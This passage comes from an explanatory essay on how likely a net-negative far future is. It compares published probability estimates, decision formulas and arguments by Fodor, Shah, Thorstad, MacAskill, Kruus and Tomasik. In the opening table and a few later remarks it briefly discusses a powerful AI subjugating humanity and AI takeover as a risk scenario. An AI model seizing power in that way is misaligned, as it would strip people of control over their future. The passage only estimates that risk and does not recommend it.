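| It has a reason to | 10% | 30% | About 10% |
| Humanity dies out or never regains control | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Result | 0.05% | 1.2% | About 8% |

Fodor's calculation and Shah's first one differ most in the last step. Fodor thought an AI's goals might change over time, as people's do, so its rule might not last. Shah saw no reason to expect an AI that had already subjugated humanity to change its mind for the better. Using Shah's 99% for that step in Fodor's calculation would raise the result from 0.05% to about 0.5%.

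Fodor also doubted that the AI methods of the time could lead to general intelligence. AI has since progressed a great deal, but even if general intelligence were certain to arrive, his total estimate would only double, to 0.1%.

As with 80,000 Hours' estimate for permanent tyranny, small disagreements about each step become large ones when the probabilities are multiplied. Fodor got his 10% figures by deciding that "unlikely" meant 10%. Someone who agreed with his 50% for the first step would reach Ord's 10% by putting about 58% on each of the other three. The 200-fold gap could therefore come from three choices between 10% and 58%, where neither figure seems unreasonable.

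Fodor said nobody should take his specific numbers very seriously, but he defended the method because it lets readers identify which step they disagree with, as his critics did. But Shah's two results show the method's limits. They differ by a factor of almost seven because he first imagined one powerful AI and then many.

### Who answers, and what they have read

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the organisers of the 2026 Summit survey had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos by prominent people who held them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

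One of the organisers accepted that the event selected for certain beliefs. But the organiser thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and pointed out that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent. These points make it less likely that the memos influenced the answers, but selection could still have skewed them. Another reader noted that people who expect human-level AI to be far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, so the results would be skewed even if the organisers had invited every leader.

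The same problem may affect the tournament. About 42% of its experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism may have made these experts more worried, or they may have been drawn to it because they were already worried.

Selection effects are even harder to judge for direct estimates of a net-negative future, because so few people have published one. People who care especially about suffering have more reason to think about the question, which might push the published numbers up. People who consider the question meaningless don't publish a number.

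Forecasters also influence one another. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%, and the experts' median was close to that, at 3%. One participant suspected that many people had treated Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic respectable answer and hadn't wanted to go above it. The public's answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Their median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one version and 1 in 15 million with another, which used different example probabilities or asked for odds instead of percentages.

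Agreement between people who have read each other's work is weaker evidence than it looks. If n equally good estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are worth only about 1.8. Stafforini's decision to hide Tomasik's answers before writing down his own was a sensible precaution, though both men had spent years in the same small movement.

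### High risk and a long future

The philosopher David Thorstad has a different worry about high estimates. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts for the sake of argument that existential risk is about 20% per century, and asks what follows. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v, the risk r is the same in every century, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then

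v × (1 − r) / r

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20%, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%. High risk therefore undermines the claim that the future is astronomically valuable, which is the usual reason for caring so much about existential risk.

The way to avoid this problem is to assume that we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is weak.

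His argument also matters for estimates of a net-negative future. If extinction risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have about a 1-in-70,000 chance of lasting another 5,000 years. It would hardly have time to fill the galaxy with happy or miserable minds. A forecaster who gives high probabilities to both extinction this century and a vast net-negative future must expect extinction risk to fall. Dickens's estimates also assume this, because he gives a fast catastrophe a 1-in-2 chance but expects civilisation to last a very long time otherwise.

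A lasting tyranny would not fit Thorstad's simple model, because humanity would survive the catastrophe. But the tyranny could last for millions of years only if humanity were protected from later extinction.

### Why give numbers at all?

With so little evidence, it might be more honest to describe the likelihood in words than to give a number. Rowe and Beard (2018) warn in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that a mistaken or overconfident number can lead to worse decisions than no number.

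But words can hide large disagreements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities from 0 to 10%, while Fodor used the same phrase for 1%. On the panel's scale, Stafforini's original 1% and his later 10% would both be "very unlikely", so readers couldn't tell that his estimate had risen tenfold. The confusion over what Tomasik meant by "net suffering" would also have been harder to spot if he and Stafforini had written "fairly likely" and "unlikely" instead of 72% and 1%.

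Numbers also let other people check whether someone's beliefs fit together. Thorstad needed numbers to make his argument about "serious" risk, and Shah could not have found where he disagreed with Fodor if Fodor had only called the risk exaggerated. The numbers don't have to be accurate for this, but people do have to say what each number measures, how they got it and how easily they would change it.

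A range is often more informative than one figure. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. If the annual chance stayed constant, the chance over a century would be about 0.1% at the low end and more than 99.9% at the high end. Rowe and Beard note that policymakers and journalists often turn such a range into a single number. The midpoint is 3.5% per year, but the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease as equally large, is about 0.08%. Quoting either one alone would give a very misleading picture of what the researchers knew.

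One person's estimate can also be an average of very different probabilities. Suppose two people both give a net-negative future a 10% chance. The first has considered many arguments, all of which support a figure between 8% and 12%. The second thinks there is a 50% chance that digital minds can suffer, and puts the probability of a net-negative future at 20% if they can and almost zero if they can't. If scientists discovered that digital minds can suffer, the second person's estimate would double, while the first person's might hardly change.

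Averages of groups have the same problem. At the end of the 2023 project, the average estimate was 0.46% among the skeptics and 23.8% in the worried group, so the average of all 22 people was about 12%. The median of all 22 was about 2.2%, halfway between the most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the worried group. Neither number is close to the median of either group, which was 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the worried group.

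## What would the number change?

People who care about the far future often put preventing human extinction first. Their main reason is that a long future would contain an enormous number of lives, which they expect to be good on balance. If survival is likely to lead to a net-negative future, that reason no longer holds.

Extinction would also kill about eight billion people, which is a strong reason to prevent it however the future would have turned out. The probability of a net-negative future mainly affects how much the far future adds to that reason, and whether some of the money and effort spent on preventing extinction would do more good elsewhere.

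### The break-even point

Suppose extinction is worth 0, and every future in which humanity survives is worth either +V or −kV. With k = 10, for example, a bad future is ten times as far below zero as a good one is above it. If p is the chance of the bad kind, given survival, then the expected value of survival is

(1 − p) × V − p × kV

This is above zero only if

p < 1 / (1 + k)

| How bad the bad future is, compared with how good the good one is (k) | Survival has positive expected value if the chance of the bad kind is below |
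|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

Working backwards from the published estimates in the same way shows how bad the bad futures would have to be before survival was no longer worth it. The answer is only rough, because the estimates are for human-inspired colonisation of space, not for survival in general.

| Estimate | Chance of a net-negative future | Survival breaks even at k = |
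|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, 2020 | Just under 50% | Just over 1 |
| Dickens, about 2017 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Stafforini, 2020 | 10% | 9 |
| Stafforini, 2015 (withdrawn) | 1% | 99 |

If good and bad futures are equally large, survival is worth having by all four estimates, though barely by Tomasik's. If bad futures are ten times as large as good ones, it is worth having only by the estimate that Stafforini withdrew.

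The value of k depends partly on facts, such as how many beings a bad future would contain, and partly on how much weight a person gives to suffering. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) compares the values of futures by asking which gambles would be worth taking instead of extinction. By that method, k is 10 for someone who considers extinction exactly as good as a gamble in which the good future is ten times as likely as the bad one.

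Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect good futures to be further from zero than bad ones. In their example with balanced values, the bad future is worth −5 and the good one +100, so k is 0.05. With those values, they could support survival even if they thought it had a 90% chance of turning out badly. Someone who thinks nothing can make up for extreme suffering has no break-even point, because any chance of such suffering is too much.

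The threshold would be lower if many surviving futures were worth almost nothing, good or bad. If half of them were, it would halve, so that with k = 10 survival would break even at about a 4.5% chance of a bad future. The threshold would also change if extinction were not worth exactly zero, which is possible because, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might colonise space in humanity's place. If whatever replaced humanity was worth −0.2V on average, and k was 1, survival would be better than extinction up to a 60% chance of a bad future.

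### Why the worst outcomes can matter more than their probability

If the future has a 90% chance of being worth +1 and a 10% chance of being worth −1, its expected value is +0.8. If one in a thousand of the bad futures is worth −100,000 instead, the expected value falls to about −9.2, even though the chance of a net-negative future is still 10%.

A small chance of an extremely bad future would be cancelled out by an equally small chance of an extremely good one. Knowing whether survival has positive expected value therefore requires estimates for both extremes, and nobody in this debate has a well-supported estimate of either.

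Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes the most extreme case. Many people feel that a future with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people would be nearly as good as a future could be. But it seems possible to make a hellish future twice as bad by making it much bigger. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems, so on this view the worst future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Survival would then have negative expected value for anyone who gave the worst future more than a one in 10²² chance.

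The researchers use this to argue against relying on an upper limit to value, not to argue for extinction. It would also be strange to let such a tiny probability settle the matter. Philosophers call doing so "fanaticism", and someone who rejects it would have to decide how improbable a terrible outcome must be before they ignore it.

### Surviving and flourishing

William MacAskill and Philip Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, use a simpler model:

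expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for surviving, is the chance of getting through this century without a near-total loss of the future's value. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity does get through, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is one better than 99.99% of the futures considered possible.

In their main example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill, a philosopher there, says similar numbers are close to his own views.

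| | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand (S = 80%, F = 10%) | 8% | |
| No catastrophe this century (S = 100%) | 10% | 2 points |
| The best feasible future, if humanity survives (F = 100%) | 80% | 72 points |

Solving the second problem would do 36 times as much good as solving the first. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all of this century's risk.

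F measures expected value, not the probability of a good future, so an F of 10% is compatible with different chances of a net-negative future. If every surviving future would be pleasant and worth a tenth of the best feasible one, that chance is zero. It is 5% if there is a 15% chance of the best feasible future, a 5% chance of one equally far below zero, and an 80% chance of one worth nothing.

MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. If F were −10%, raising S from 80% to 100% would lower the expected value from −8% to −10%, so preventing catastrophe would do harm. Their model allows for this, since they count risks of astronomical suffering under F, but none of their examples has a negative F.

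Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two essays in the same series with MacAskill, has said that they left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that neither of them thinks such futures are very unlikely or can be ignored. The 10% is therefore not evidence that MacAskill thinks a net-negative future is unlikely.

The full text of the argument, which MacAskill (2026) reposted as *Supplement*, includes a calculation about which worlds need saving. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well or badly run. F is 19% in the well-run world and 1% in the badly run one, for an average of 10%. The risk of catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, so the expected F in the world they saved is only 1.9%.

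Slightly different numbers would make the result negative. If F were 25% in the well-run world and −5% in the badly run one, the average would still be 10%, but the expected F in a world that somebody had saved would be −3.5%. Preventing the catastrophe would then be bad for the long term, even though the future's expected value was positive. MacAskill accepts that this could happen, because badly run worlds may also be more prone to threats that lead to great suffering.

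He also mentions an argument for the opposite correlation. If much better AI algorithms are possible, AI takeover is more likely, but a good future could also achieve more with the same computers. A world that avoided takeover might then have an unusually valuable future. He finds this argument less convincing but considers the question debatable.

### Saving the future and improving it

*Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought published in January 2026, has a formula for actions that affect both survival and the quality of what follows. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The letter b marks the baseline, in which the time or money goes to waste, and x marks the action. The action's total impact is

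(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The researchers call the first part existential impact and the second part trajectory impact. They use the distinction to argue against "Maxipok", a rule of thumb from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It says that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

In one example, small terrorist groups can make weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. A world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce diversity and bring permanent authoritarian controls, making the future 5% less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = +1 and the trajectory impact is 95 − 100 = −5. The total is −4, but under Maxipok, governments should still form the world government.

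Suppose instead the future is worth −100, and a world government would improve it to −95. The existential impact is −1, because a bad future becomes more likely, and the trajectory impact is +5, for a total of +4.

Making humanity's survival more likely does good only if the future has positive expected value, while improving what happens if humanity survives does good either way. Someone who can't tell whether the expected value is positive therefore has more reason to work on improving the future.

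### Does not knowing make the future worth zero?

In the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), Nicholas Kruus argues that the standard case for preventing extinction ignores uncertainty about whether the future will be good. The usual calculation multiplies a small reduction in risk by the number of future lives and assumes those lives are worth living on average. With 10¹⁴ future lives, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving a million people.

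Kruus doubts that anyone can know this about lives thousands or millions of years away, since even economic and political forecasts usually become unreliable within ten years. He argues that if we know nothing about how good the far future will be, we should treat good and bad futures as equally likely. The expected value of the far future is then zero, and only the lives of people alive today count in favour of preventing extinction.

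He applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on health systems, which might reduce the risk of a biological existential catastrophe by a hundredth. In the original calculation, such a catastrophe means the loss of 10¹⁶ years of life, and saving one year costs between 13 cents and $1,600, depending on how likely the catastrophe is. Kruus estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

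If only people alive today count, 4 × 10¹¹ years of life are at stake, 25,000 times fewer. By the same formula, the cost should rise to between about $3,100 and $39 million. Kruus gets between $32 and $395,000, about a hundred times less, apparently because he didn't account for the programme removing only a hundredth of the risk. The correction strengthens his point, since the charities are now better value on every estimate.

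The same mistake affects his more optimistic result, that a 50.1% chance of a good future would be enough for the programme to beat the charities on four of the six estimates. With the missing factor restored, and with good and bad futures equally large, the chance of a good future would have to be about 66%. The chance of a net-negative future would then have to be below about 34%, which is lower than the break-even point of 50% because the money could do good elsewhere. Stafforini's estimate of 10% is below that threshold, but Dickens's 40% is not.

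Kruus's conclusion is fragile because it requires an exact balance. With 10²⁴ future lives, he finds that even a 50.00000001% chance of a good future would give survival an astronomical expected value. The evidence is unlikely to be so evenly balanced. For example, Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument that few future agents will want others to suffer is at least a slight reason for optimism.

### Can anyone improve the far future?

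MacAskill wants more people to work on the quality of the future. His examples include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving AI systems good values, deciding what rights digital minds should have, and deciding who may use the resources of space.

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would achieve. One company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules on space or AI rights may need international agreement, and people may oppose rights for AI out of self-interest. The work might also take too long. He says the work looks better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away, so this objection is serious for anyone who shares Christiano's view that superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year.

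MacAskill replies that preventing AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, when there was almost nowhere to work on it, and that early research and new organisations changed this. He roughly guesses that the problem of a poor future is 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, these guesses would make improving the future's quality a much higher priority than survival, but he claims only that the two are comparable, probably because he is so unsure about tractability.

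Making good futures better does not necessarily prevent net-negative ones. Turning one percentage point of worthless futures into the best feasible future adds one point to F, while turning the same share of futures with k = 10 into worthless ones adds ten. People who expect very bad futures therefore have reason to concentrate on preventing them, even if they accept MacAskill's whole model.

### Leaving the decision to wiser successors

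Another common conclusion, based on the option value argument, is that humanity should keep its options open. Extinction is permanent, but a surviving civilisation could learn more about what makes a future good and stop expanding if that turned out to be a mistake.

The option value argument fails for many of the worst futures. As *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* explains, a civilisation that is causing terrible suffering probably lacks the wish or the ability to stop. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that the option value of preventing extinction is small, because they expect most of the harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people today would.

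Suppose survival has an 80% chance of leading to a future worth +1 and a 20% chance of leading to one worth −10. Its expected value is then −1.2. If survivors always ended the bad future before it did any harm, the expected value would rise to +0.8. If they did so only a tenth of the time, it would rise to −1.0.

Even careful reflection might not help. One commenter imagined paperclip maximisers that reflect at length on whether their paperclips should be green or blue. Humans, too, could reflect and still accept severe punishment, or enormous suffering for the sake of even more happiness.

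Lukas Gloor, quoted in the same essay, thinks option value still has some force. Wiser successors could reduce whatever risks remained, and might discover something that changed which futures looked dangerous. But he doesn't think this is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who assigns only a small probability to the view that creating happiness matters as much as preventing suffering.

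MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a more demanding goal than survival. A viatopia is a society that doesn't yet know what the best future looks like but is well placed to find out and get there. It might have a low risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. This partly answers the objection, because decision-makers would be less likely to be indifferent or cruel. But somebody has to build such a society before a less careful group locks in its own plans, so the proposal faces the same problems of tractability and time.

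### Why pessimists still cooperate

Tomasik thinks space colonisation will probably increase suffering, but he recommends compromise rather than opposition. People who worry about suffering would let others spread into space, and in return those others would take more precautions against suffering.

Tomasik favours compromise over fighting colonisation mainly because he expects somebody to go on developing the technology whatever its critics do, and those who develop it to end up with most of the power. If fighting had a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing all the suffering from colonisation, it would prevent 0.1% of that suffering in expectation. A compromise with a 1-in-10 chance of preventing a fifth of the suffering would prevent 2%. Compromise would also be useful if Tomasik turned out to be wrong and colonisation reduced suffering.

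Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. In political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies never cheated first. Tomasik concludes that people who want to reduce suffering shouldn't cheat first either, though they might temporarily stop cooperating if the other side ignored their concerns. Working against humanity's expansion could also make them despised and discredit their ideas.

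They could start with small agreements. For example, two donors funding opposite sides of the argument over colonisation could both cancel their donations and give the money to a project they both support.

Supporters of colonisation, however, may have little reason to keep their side of a bargain. In repeated games, players have reason to cooperate because others can punish cheating later. Once one group had permanent control of space, it could break its promises without being punished. A compromise would therefore need safeguards that took effect before any group gained that control, such as limits on simulating suffering minds, built into the AI systems that would carry out the expansion.
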